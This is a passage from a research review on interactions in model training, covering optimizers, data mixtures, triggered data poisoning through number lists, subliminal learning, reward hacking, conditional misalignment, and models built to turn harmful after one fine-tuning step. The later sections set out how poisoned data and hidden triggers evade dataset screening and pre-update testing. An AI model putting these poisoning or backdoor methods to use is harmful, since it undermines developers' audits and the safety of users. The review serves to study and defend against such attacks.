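Some of these dependences could disappear if developers retuned everything after each change. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested this by comparing five optimizers and retuning each one at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012 nats, but at 2 million tokens it came third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. Switching from SOAP to Shampoo therefore raises the loss at the smaller batch sizes and lowers it at 2 million tokens, and poor tuning probably doesn't explain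 the reversal. Muon and Shampoo also changed order, but by less than 0.004 nats each way, which is about the size of the noise between repeat runs in Sengupta's experiment.

Developers could deal with this more easily if they had a rule for adjusting their settings. Dang and colleagues tried 216 rules for adjusting the settings of Muon and AdamW as the batch size grows. The rule that worked best for language models did no better than leaving the settings unchanged on an image-recognition task.

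### Stacking methods against overfitting

A model overfits when it learns details of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Regularization methods, such as weight decay, prevent this. Using two of them together is sometimes redundant, because one already prevents the overfitting that the other would have prevented.

In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 1 billion tokens many times, which makes overfitting a serious problem. Small batches helped, probably because their noisier updates make it harder for the model to memorize the data. Repacking, which cuts the documents into new training sequences on every pass, reduced the loss by 0.060 nats with batches of 512 sequences but by only 0.006 with batches of 64, apparently because the noise from small batches had already prevented most of the overfitting that repacking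 would prevent.

Two other methods reinforced each other. Weight tying uses the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. Embedding decay applies weight decay to those parameters, which many pipelines exempt. With batches of 512, tying alone gained 0.003 nats and embedding decay alone gained 0.014, but together they gained 0.034, twice the sum. The interaction, the 0.017 beyond that sum, is much larger than the spread of about 0.003 that Min measured between runs on different data samples at a batch size of 256. A developer using an add-one test would probably have rejected weight tying.

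*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) has a similar example. Increasing the batch size during training lowered the loss at a weight decay of 0.1, but at 0.01 the advantage nearly vanished by the end of training.

Geiping and Goldstein (2022) had already found a similar dependence in *Cramming*, where they looked for the best language model they could train on one graphics processor in a day. Moving the normalization layers to the start of each block of the network helped little by itself, but it kept training stable under an aggressive learning-rate schedule that they could not use otherwise.

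Some methods that help on their own do harm when combined. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2021) studied two such methods for image classifiers: ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, and mixup, a form of data augmentation that trains a network on blends of two images. Classifiers tend to be overconfident, so each method alone improves calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, by lowering confidence. Using both lowered confidence too far and made calibration worse. Once the researchers knew that both methods lowered confidence, they easily fixed the problem by applying mixup only to the kinds of image on which the model was still overconfident.

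### Shares of variance in a 175-run experiment

In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on Arabic text with every combination of seven corpus sizes (25 million to 2 billion tokens), five weight decays and five learning rates. This full factorial design required 175 runs and has none of the aliasing in Sengupta's fractional design. Each run passed over its corpus 100 times, and the researchers recorded the lowest loss it reached on new Arabic text.

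They then split up the variance, which measures how widely the 175 losses spread around their average. The share for corpus size is the fraction of the original variance that remains when each run's loss is replaced with the average of the 25 runs that had the same corpus size. The share for learning rate works the same way, with averages over 35 runs. The share for their interaction is what the two factors explain together minus the sum of their separate shares.

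| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Corpus size | 58.1% |
| Interaction of corpus size and learning rate | 37.5% |
| Learning rate | 4.4% |
| Everything else, including weight decay | less than 0.1% per term |

The learning rate may still matter a lot despite the 4.4%. In a hypothetical experiment with two corpora and two learning rates, the losses might be 3 and 4 on the small corpus and 4 and 3 on the large one. Both learning rates average 3.5, so the learning rate's own share is zero and the interaction's share is 100%. Yet choosing the wrong learning rate raises the loss by 1 on either corpus.

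For the same reason, an interaction can't be attributed to just one of its factors. Jeha and colleagues attribute 96% of the variance to corpus size by adding the interaction's 37.5% to corpus size's own share. Adding the same 37.5% to the learning rate's own share would attribute 42% to the learning rate.

The shares of variance also depend on which values the researchers chose to test. Much of the interaction comes from the lowest learning rate, 0.0001, which left the model badly undertrained on large corpora and did less damage on small ones. When Jeha and colleagues kept only settings whose average loss was within 9% of the best, corpus size accounted for 94% to 96% of the variance, which left little for the interaction. With a looser cutoff that kept 15 of the 25 settings, corpus size accounted for 80%.

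Neither figure is definitive, because dropping settings that did badly is bound to make the choice of settings look less important, while including a learning rate that no competent developer would use makes it look more important. The filtered figure is more relevant to a developer who already knows roughly what works, and the unfiltered one is a better guide for one who carries a setting over to an unfamiliar pipeline, where it might perform badly.

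The best setting of a hyperparameter can change even when the hyperparameter explains little of the variance. Weight decay and its interactions explained almost none of the variance, but the best weight decay was high for small corpora and fell to the lowest value tested once the corpus reached 500 million tokens.

Jeha and colleagues also trained larger models on mixtures of Arabic and English, varying the weight decay, the learning rate and how many times the Arabic text could repeat. Here the interactions became much more prominent in the largest model:

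| Share of variance | 380M parameters | 600M | 1.43B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three single effects | 84% | 69% | 12% |
| Pairwise interactions | 15% | 29% | 50% |
| Three-way interaction and noise | 1% | 2% | 39% |

The 39% comes mostly from five combinations of learning rate and weight decay with unusually bad results. Without them, the figure drops to about 4%. The pairwise interactions remain, so at this size the best learning rate depends on the weight decay.

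In practice this had little effect on loss. The researchers took the best settings from the 150-million-parameter model and scaled them for larger models with a standard rule. On the bilingual mixtures, the resulting loss was within 0.6% of the best they found by searching at each size. Interactions can therefore dominate the results across a wide grid of settings but hardly matter to a developer who starts near a good one.

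### Adding and screening data sources

The bilingual runs also show a data source interacting with hyperparameter tuning. These are the lowest Arabic losses for the model with 1.43 billion parameters and 200 million tokens of Arabic, from Jeha and colleagues:

| | Arabic only | Arabic and English |
|---|---|---|
| Settings from the small model | 3.089 | 2.692 |
| Settings tuned at this size | 2.995 | 2.678 |

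Hyperparameter tuning gained 0.094 without English text and 0.014 with it. English text and heavier weight decay both limit overfitting on the repeated Arabic, so they are partly redundant.

The pattern was different on a test of science questions in Arabic. With the lowest-loss version of each model, tuning added 1.2 percentage points without English data and 3.7 with it, so the two changes seemed to reinforce each other. With the most accurate versions, tuning added 1.5 points without English data and 1.4 with it, so the effects were roughly additive. The same four pipelines can therefore appear redundant, reinforcing or independent, depending on the test and on which version of each model is used.

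Developers of large models can't test every combination of data sources. For *Olmo 3* (December 2025), a family of open models, the Allen Institute for AI used short runs to screen candidate sources for a late stage of pretraining. Each run mixed one source with ordinary web text, and the researchers compared it with a run on web text alone. They then tested mixes of the promising sources in full runs of 100 billion tokens. The mixes improved over five rounds of testing, but gains in some domains came with losses in others.

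The budget is fixed, so adding mathematics leaves less room for other data, and scores that depend on that other data can fall without any interaction. A trade-off of this kind therefore isn't evidence that a source passed its screening and then failed in the mix. Comparing one round with the next can't show whether that happened if several sources change between them. The direct test is a leave-one-out run that redistributes the removed source's tokens proportionally among the remaining sources.

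The short runs capture the interaction between each new source and web text, while only the full runs capture interactions among the new sources.

### Mixtures as experiments

Because the shares of a mixture have to add up to 1, the interaction formula for changes that are on or off doesn't apply directly. You can't add legal documents and hold everything else constant. Food scientists and chemists have the same problem with recipes, and statisticians developed a formula for it in the 1950s. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, apply it to pretraining data. If xᵢ is the share of source i, the predicted loss is

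loss = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where the second sum runs over all pairs of sources. The coefficient βᵢ is the loss the formula predicts for training on source i alone. If every βᵢⱼ is zero, the loss of a mixture is just the weighted average of those losses. A negative βᵢⱼ means that sources i and j do better together than the average predicts, and a positive one means that they do worse.

Mao and Du fitted the formula to 512 models from an earlier project, RegMix. Each model had only 1 million parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens from a different mixture of 17 sources. Adding the pairwise terms improved the fit by far more than chance would explain. A method that sets weak coefficients to zero kept 63 of the 136 pairs. Of those 63, 51 lowered the loss and 12 raised it.

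The four largest coefficients are all for web text, which combined well with scientific papers from arXiv (−2.62), biomedical articles (−2.36), court documents (−2.31) and computer code (−2.24). For a mixture of half web text and half arXiv papers, the formula predicts a loss 2.62 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.66 lower than the average of the two sources alone. All four partners look unattractive by their single coefficients, so a screening test that left out web text could reject sources that are valuable in the mix. The worst pair was mathematics problems with biomedical abstracts, at +1.62.

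Mao and Du interpret the results for web text as complementarity, but diminishing returns would produce much the same pattern. Since the shares add up to 1, the square of one share can be rewritten as

xᵢ² = xᵢ − Σ xᵢxⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other sources. Suppose web text helps a lot at first and less as its share grows. The loss then contains a positive multiple of the square of its share, which appears in the fitted formula as a negative coefficient between web text and every other source. The strongest negative coefficients do pair web text with a wide range of sources and are of broadly similar size. Either way, a developer should replace some web text with something else, but if diminishing returns are the explanation, it matters less what the replacement is.

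Ignoring interactions still works surprisingly well for ranking mixtures. Mao and Du used the formula fitted to the tiny models to predict which mixtures would do better in models with 1 billion parameters. It put 86% of pairs of mixtures in the right order without the pairwise terms and 94% with them. This test had only 64 mixtures, but the pairwise terms also helped at the two smaller sizes. The effects of data sources on loss therefore carried over well to a model a thousand times larger, at least for ranking. However, widely different mixtures are easier to rank, and a formula with 86% accuracy could still be wrong about a source whose value comes mainly from being combined with other sources.

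## Can training data be judged harmless on its own?

Training data can't be reliably judged harmless on its own. Separate tests of data sources predict fairly well how mixtures rank on loss, but they can fail to predict behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of datasets that had little or no visible effect separately and a large effect together. However, their models were small, and they constructed the data to produce this effect. In most other studies, adding clean data weakened the effect of bad data or made little difference.

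### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. The main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which the student picks up a trait of the teacher from text that has no apparent connection with that trait. In the standard example, researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those lists then starts to name the owl as its favorite animal.

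The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their own experiments show that more than simple preferences can pass this way. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer unrelated instructions, and trained a student on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

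Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. A model represents text internally as numbers called activations. An instruction to love owls shifts the activations in a roughly constant direction, known as a steering vector. The shift makes the model more likely to mention owls and slightly changes which numbers it picks when it continues a list of numbers. A student model with the same starting parameters can imitate those lists by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. Other models represent concepts differently, so the pattern in the numbers doesn't correspond to owls for them. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher model's activations while the teacher wrote the lists, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

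### Number lists and a name

Clarke and colleagues made this setup depend on the user's name. They instructed the teacher, the open model Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for users who introduced themselves as Michael. They kept only replies that were correctly formatted lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. The same model, without the instruction, then wrote lists for users with other names or no name. They call the first kind of list "poisoned" and the second "clean".

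The students were copies of the original model. After training each one, the researchers gave it ten everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name Michael. A student trained on 5,000 lists from the German teacher never answered in German, and neither did students trained only on clean lists. But a student trained on the 5,000 lists together with 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

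The interaction formula gives 72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 72 percentage points, so the whole effect is interaction. Small separate effects that the tests missed can't account for it. Each zero comes from about 150 answers across three training runs. If the true rate were 2%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no German in all 150, and two effects of that size would add up to only 4 points.

Adding clean lists also means training for longer, which could itself have raised the rate of German answers. To check, the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the rate stayed at 0%. They also trained on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, and the rate never exceeded 4%. Removing the names from all the data brought the rate to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%. They tested the effect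 of training steps only at the two ends of the range, so part of the increase in between could come from longer training.

Another experiment kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a second, independent set of runs, the same 30% share gave only 36.7%, and the peak came at 35%. The rate therefore does seem to rise and then fall as the poisoned share grows, but the height of the peak seems to vary between sets of runs.

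Gemma-3-4b-it, a model with 4 billion parameters, showed the same effect even more strongly. Its rate rose from 0% to 98.7% as the researchers added clean lists. But Gemma didn't need the clean lists when there were enough poisoned ones. Training on 15,000 poisoned lists alone gave a rate of 0%, while training on 100,000 gave between 54% and 84%. A developer who screened a 15,000-example sample of that larger dataset would have passed it. Whether a dataset appears harmless on its own can therefore depend on how much of it the developer tests.

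### Why clean data can strengthen an effect

Each poisoned list answers a request for numbers that mentions Michael, and either the request or the name could account for the list's shift toward German. A student trained only on these lists has no evidence about which one matters. Clean lists rule out the request as the explanation, because they answer the same kind of request without the name and show no shift.

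Clarke and colleagues express this idea as a ridge regression, a method that fits coefficients to data while penalizing large ones. Let θ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned lists. The student attributes part of it, t, to the task and another part, g, to the trigger, which here is the name. Training then roughly minimizes

n_p(θ − t − g)² + q n_c t² + a t² + c g²

The first term is the error on the *n_p* poisoned examples. The second is the error on the *n_c* clean examples, where attributing the trait to the task is a mistake. The factor *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. A model represents the kind of task much more strongly than a name, so attaching the trait to the task takes a smaller adjustment, which makes *a* much smaller than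 *c*.

The two middle terms combine into (a + q n_c)t². In this formula, then, clean examples have exactly the same effect as a heavier penalty on blaming the task. Setting the derivatives with respect to t and g to zero gives

n_p(θ − t − g) = (a + q n_c)t = cg

This means that the part attributed to the task is t = cg/(a + q n_c), and the part that the student fails to learn is θ − t − g = cg/n_p. These two parts and g add up to θ. Dividing g by that total gives the fraction of the trait that the student attaches to the trigger:

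L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 to illustrate the formula. With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, it divides the trait as follows:

| Share of the trait | No clean examples | 100,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attached to the task | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Attached to the trigger (L) | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Not learned | 0.01 | 0.23 |

Without clean data, the student learns nearly all of the trait but attaches it to number requests, where it can't show because the answers contain only numbers. Everyday questions contain the name but no number request, so only the part of the trait attached to the name affects the answers. If the added data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03. Even unlimited clean data can't raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), or about 0.77 here.

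The researchers also looked for a similar effect inside the network by measuring the activations of two students. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved one student's activations slightly toward German, by 100 units on prompts with Michael and 51 on prompts with other names. Training on 5,000 of those lists plus the clean ones moved the other student's activations by 600 units on prompts with Michael. The poisoned lists therefore had an effect on their own, but it was too weak to show up in the answers.

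The formula reproduces the shape of the results but can't predict actual rates, since nobody measured a or c. It also omits the optimizer and the batch size, both of which mattered in the experiments. Without clean data, it limits L to a/(a + c), about 0.03 with these constants, regardless of the number of poisoned examples, yet Gemma learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone. With q = 1, the formula puts the peak at a poisoned share of 50%. A peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.18, which is surprisingly low for clean requests that differ from the poisoned ones only in the name. Clarke and colleagues call the model a simplified hypothesis, which seems right.

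### Birds, digits and reward hacking

The effect doesn't require subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues also found it in three experiments where the training answers did not come from a teacher with a hidden trait:

| Experiment | Behavior measured, with the trigger present | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird names | Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
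| Digit classifier | Certain digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Reward hacking | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B trained on 600 requests from "Michael" to name a bird, answered with names from a book that were common in 1838 but have since gone out of use. The clean data was up to 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names from the same book that are still in use. Afterward the model often answered Michael's questions about unrelated subjects, such as energy or immigration, as if it were the 19th century. A language model graded the answers and put the rate at 71.9%, but it was lenient, so the true rate is probably well below that. When a person checked 220 answers that the grader had marked as 19th-century (all from the Gemma version of the experiment), only 55.5% had a coherent persona, and a stricter second rater accepted even fewer.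 But answers to users with other names rarely showed even fragments of the persona, so the difference between Michael and other users holds.

The digit classifier is a small image network, so it helps check that the effect isn't peculiar to language models. The researchers put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all 7, and included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training on this data, the network misread 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the quantity of data wasn't the cause. All these runs used the same number of training steps.

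The poisoned digits did harm on their own, however. The network trained on them without the clean images also misread 83.5% of unpatched images of 0 to 4 as 7s, which any basic accuracy test would have caught. Adding the clean images corrected this fault but created a hidden one on other digits. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on which error is measured.

The reward-hacking experiment is the closest to a real safety problem, and its effect is the smallest. Reward hacking means gaming the measure that decides whether a task counts as done. Training a model on a narrow bad behavior like this can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One countermeasure, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behavior. The aim is for the model to associate the behavior with the instruction and behave normally without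 it.

Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. When all of them showed reward hacking under such an instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned with the same instruction present, up from 4.3% before training. The rate more than doubled, to 15.7%, when only a fifth of the examples showed reward hacking and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, this second model's rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

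These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the training pass at which that run scored highest. Models trained only on the ordinary answers scored 5.4% by the same method, so the inflation is too small to explain 15.7%. The increase is still modest, and it appeared in a small model under one unusual instruction.

### How far the result extends

All the language models in these experiments had 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. Nearly every run used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. When Clarke and colleagues updated all of Gemma's parameters instead, the model learned to answer Michael in German in all nine runs, but lost the behavior in six of them as training continued.

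The optimizer also mattered. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of AdamW, Gemma never answered in German. In the bird experiment, SGD produced a weak persona that appeared about equally often with and without the name. Blank and colleagues had already argued that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, which scales the updates to each parameter separately.

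Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, give a reason to doubt this. In their experiments, SGD passed on a trait with 100,000 different examples but not with 10,000 examples repeated for the same number of training steps. Clarke and colleagues' SGD runs used 30,000 lists, so they may have had too few different examples.

The effect never appeared with one dataset, risky financial advice. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model on it, that data alone made the model misaligned, and they found no case in which clean data was necessary. This is less worrying for someone screening data, because testing the dataset alone would reveal the problem.

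### When clean data dilutes

Several studies have found that clean data weakens the effect of bad data. Clarke and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated subliminal learning by having an unbiased teacher write a quarter of the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) varied the share of bad answers in sets of 6,000 examples and reports that misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice but only at 75% for computer code.

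Because the total was fixed, each clean example replaced a bad one, so this experiment can't separate the effect of adding clean data from that of removing bad data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, avoided this problem by keeping the number of malicious documents fixed. The documents had about the same effect on models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Further training on clean data alone weakened the effect somewhat. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding unrelated chat data to a fixed amount of bad data slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but didn't eliminate it.

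The regression model suggests why the direction can differ. Without a trigger, the student can attribute the trait only to the task, and the fraction it learns is

n_p / (n_p + a + q n_c)

This value falls with every matching clean example. With the same constants as before, it drops from 0.99 to 0.05 when 100,000 clean examples join 5,000 poisoned ones, which is ordinary dilution. If the poisoned examples have a feature that the clean ones lack, the same clean data ties the trait to that feature. Schrodi and colleagues' data had no such feature, so their result is compatible with the German one. The formula is incomplete, though, because it assumes that a trait tied to number requests never appears in ordinary conversation, and the preference for owls does.

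The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0%. When they replaced half of the lists, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers, so unrelated data didn't cancel the effect as long as some matching data remained. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instruction data still produced a rate of 9.7%, while mathematics problems produced 6.0%, no more than the poisoned data alone. Real training mixtures contain plenty of both related and unrelated data, and nobody has measured which has the larger effect at that scale.

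### Misbehavior that appears only in some contexts

Even where clean data reduces misbehavior, it may leave some that ordinary tests don't find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure computer code and helpful chat answers. On a standard set of questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 25.0% of the answers were misaligned at that 90% share. Reducing the insecure code to 20% of the data lowered the rate only to 22.3%.

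On some questions, misalignment under the coding instruction peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. The researchers trained additional models to check that this wasn't noise. Misalignment averaged over all questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, so an average can hide interactions that go in different directions.

Dubiński and colleagues propose an explanation close to Clarke and colleagues'. A model can fit bad examples by misbehaving more in general or by misbehaving in contexts like those of the examples. Benign data penalizes the general tendency, since it contains many cases where the model should behave well, but it penalizes the context-specific one much less. The benign data still nearly eliminated misbehavior on ordinary prompts.

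Insecure code makes GPT-4o misbehave when it is the only training data, so a developer could catch the problem by training a model on that dataset alone and testing it. A standard test of the model trained on the mixture would miss the problem. With the German number lists, testing a model trained on that dataset alone would miss it too.

### Screening datasets one at a time

Reading a dataset or running a filter over it would not help a developer screen number lists that contain only integers. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) found that neither keyword nor semantic screening could distinguish normal data from innocent-looking data that shifts a model's preferences, for example toward pandas. The paper's own method, which estimates a dataset's effect before any training, did better. It predicted that the preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and it actually rose to 30.0%. But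 a prediction for one dataset, like a test of one dataset, can miss interactions with other data unless the developer also makes a prediction for the mixture.

A developer can test the candidate dataset more directly by training a model on it and measuring the model's behavior, but in the German experiment this gave 0%. Mixing the candidate with standard data, as the Allen Institute for AI did when it screened sources for their effect on Olmo 3's performance, might not help either. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data also gave 0%, so a screen that used unrelated data could have passed the poisoned lists. A better test adds the candidate to the data the developer plans to use, though this can still miss an interaction if another team adds matching clean data at the same time.

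Suppose the poisoned lists are already in the pipeline, unnoticed, and a developer then tests adding the clean ones. The rate of German answers to Michael jumps from 0% to 72%, so the clean lists appear to be the cause. A leave-one-out test doesn't identify the harmful dataset, because removing either one brings the rate back to 0%, and each is therefore assigned the full 72 percentage points. These measurements can't distinguish the two datasets, so someone has to look at how each was made.

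The choice of test prompts matters just as much. If one in a thousand prompts mentions Michael, a 72% rate on those prompts comes to 0.07% overall. A developer who tests the final model on 1,000 prompts would expect less than one German answer and would probably overlook the behavior. One remedy is to write test prompts that imitate the distinctive features of each training source, such as its templates, system prompts and formatting. That requires knowing which features matter, and in some of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments the triggers included instructions that meant the opposite of the one in the training data.

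Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that identify a source before mixing the data, though they haven't tested this. Measuring a model's activations could also give an earlier warning than behavioral tests. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while behavioral tests still showed 0% misalignment. The researchers already knew what kind of misbehavior they were looking for, which made detection easier than it would be in a real audit.

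A dataset's effect can depend on the training method as much as on the other data. Feng and colleagues trained student models on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. After full fine-tuning, the student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time. With the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, it did so 87% of the time. Someone who approved the lists after testing them with full fine-tuning would have had no reason to expect the LoRA result. Feng and colleagues conclude that audits of synthetic data should take into account how developers will use the data.

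Screening datasets separately is still worth doing, because it can catch data like the risky financial advice, which causes misalignment on its own. But a pass shows only that this amount of the data, with this training method and accompanying data, didn't produce the measured behavior on the prompts tested. If a developer changes the mixture or the training method, that result no longer covers the model.

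## Does an update's effect depend on earlier training?

The same update can have very different effects on two models that behave alike, because training acts on a model's parameters and different parameters can produce the same answers. In the interaction formula, the earlier training is one change and the update is the other. Researchers have built models in which this interaction is very large, but there is much less evidence of it in ordinary pipelines. One reason is that the best-known experiments on fragile safety training apply an update to only one kind of starting model, so they measure the effect of a single change.

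### Same answers, different parameters

Suppose a network has one input x, two parameters w₁ and w₂, and output w₂w₁x. The output equals the input when both parameters are 1, and also when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell these two networks apart.

Now train each network for one step on an example with input 1 and correct output 1.1. Gradient descent on the squared error moves each parameter in proportion to the other one, so the product w₂w₁ changes by about

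−ηe(w₁² + w₂²)

where η is the learning rate and e is the error, here 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first network's output rises from 1 to 1.002 and the second's from 1 to 1.100. One network has closed 2% of the gap and the other has closed all of it.

In a larger network, the hidden difference can also affect answers unrelated to the training example. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this by using a matrix A to rewrite two consecutive layers, W₂W₁, as (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁). A and its inverse cancel out, so every answer stays the same, but A changes how the layers respond to training. If the first layer has at least two outputs, someone can choose A so that one training step on harmless data moves the answer to a particular question to any value they want. The model then gives no forbidden answers before the update and one after it, and even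 unlimited questioning beforehand would not reveal the problem. The number of forbidden answers that someone can hide this way grows linearly with the width of the layer.

The proof covers one step of plain gradient descent on the squared error, with every layer frozen except the last two, which are linear. Bakman and colleagues write that the argument extends to other differentiable loss functions. The proof also requires the harmless data to produce some error, since otherwise the step changes nothing. It excludes a few special cases in which the inputs line up exactly.

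Whoever picks A already knows the update data, the learning rate and the target answer. The theorem therefore shows that for every update there is some model it would break, but it does not show that a single model would break under every update. It rules out a guarantee based only on a model's answers, without establishing how often ordinary training produces a model that a given update would break.

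### Models built to fail after one step

In their language model experiments, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on two objectives at once instead of using the matrix construction. One objective favored safe answers from the current model. The other favored harmful answers from the model with the parameters it would have after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

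They then took one real training step on each model, and did the same with the original models for comparison. These are the shares of unsafe answers from the Llama models on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests:

| Update | Original model | Specially trained model | Interaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 4.6% | |
| One step on Alpaca | 2.7% | 91.5% | 86.7 |
| One step on Dolly, another set of instructions | 1.3% | 77.7% | 74.3 |
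| One step on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems | 2.5% | 7.7% | 3.1 |

Nearly all of the harm from the Alpaca step comes from its interaction with the special training. The special training alone adds about 2 points, and the step alone adds almost nothing. Similar training also hid dishonesty and private information. One version of Llama answered 55% of a set of trivia questions correctly before the Alpaca step and 6% after it.

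The last two rows of the table show how much the interaction depends on the update. The hidden behavior carried over from Alpaca to a different collection of instructions but hardly at all to mathematics problems. On Llama, the special training worked with a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.0001 but failed with 0.00001, because the model already gave unsafe answers to 46% of the AdvBench requests before any update. Bakman and colleagues always used the same rate for the special training and the update, so it is unclear whether an update at a lower rate would have left the hidden behavior dormant.

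Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme cases are common in standard pipelines. Their experiment used a training objective that favored harmful behavior after a future update, which ordinary training lacks. They suggest that milder versions, which take several updates to appear, may arise naturally, but they didn't test this. The experiment matters most to developers who build on parameters that somebody else trained, since a hostile supplier could use this method. Retesting the model after the update would easily reveal a failure rate of 91.5%, but a developer who tested the update only on a different model could miss it.

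### Harmless data and lost refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that safety training had taught to refuse nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 examples that contained neither harmful content nor refusals. The models then complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests, depending on the model, its safety training and the dataset. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10% after similar fine-tuning.

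Unusual examples may be enough to break a model's refusals, as some researchers have found, but they aren't necessary. Guo and colleagues tested the common explanation that a few such examples move the parameters in a direction that conflicts with safety training. They compared random examples with those that conflicted most and least with safety training, and all three selections did similar damage.

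The 85.7% is the effect of a single change, fine-tuning, on the safety-trained model, so an ordinary add-one test would reveal the problem. If the baseline were the model before safety training, the same loss of refusals would count as an interaction. Suppose a model complies with 80% of harmful requests before safety training, whether or not it is fine-tuned on the harmless examples. Safety training alone lowers the rate to 0%, and fine-tuning on the harmless examples afterward raises it back to 80%. The interaction is then 80 − 0 − 80 + 80 = 80 percentage points. Fine-tuning raises compliance only in the safety-trained model because it removes the refusals that safety training added.

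Guo and colleagues also found evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of the safety training in place. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Without further training, starting the model's answer with a few words typical of a refusal halved the rate of compliance. Training on a few safety examples restored the refusals. A model's current answers therefore poorly predict how it will respond to more safety training.

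The damage also depended on the training method. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning reduced the early loss of refusals, but it helped less as the amount of data grew. LoRA can also strengthen other unwanted effects of fine-tuning. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with number lists, the smallest LoRA adapters passed on a hidden preference that full fine-tuning mostly didn't.

### Why damage might accelerate

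Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. They assume that safe behavior is sensitive to movement in only a few directions in parameter space. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task at first moves the parameters at right angles to those directions, so the early steps look safe. But the curvature of the fine-tuning loss gradually bends the path toward the sensitive directions. The distance moved along them grows with the square of the training time t. Since the harm grows with the square of that distance, it grows at least as fast as t⁴.

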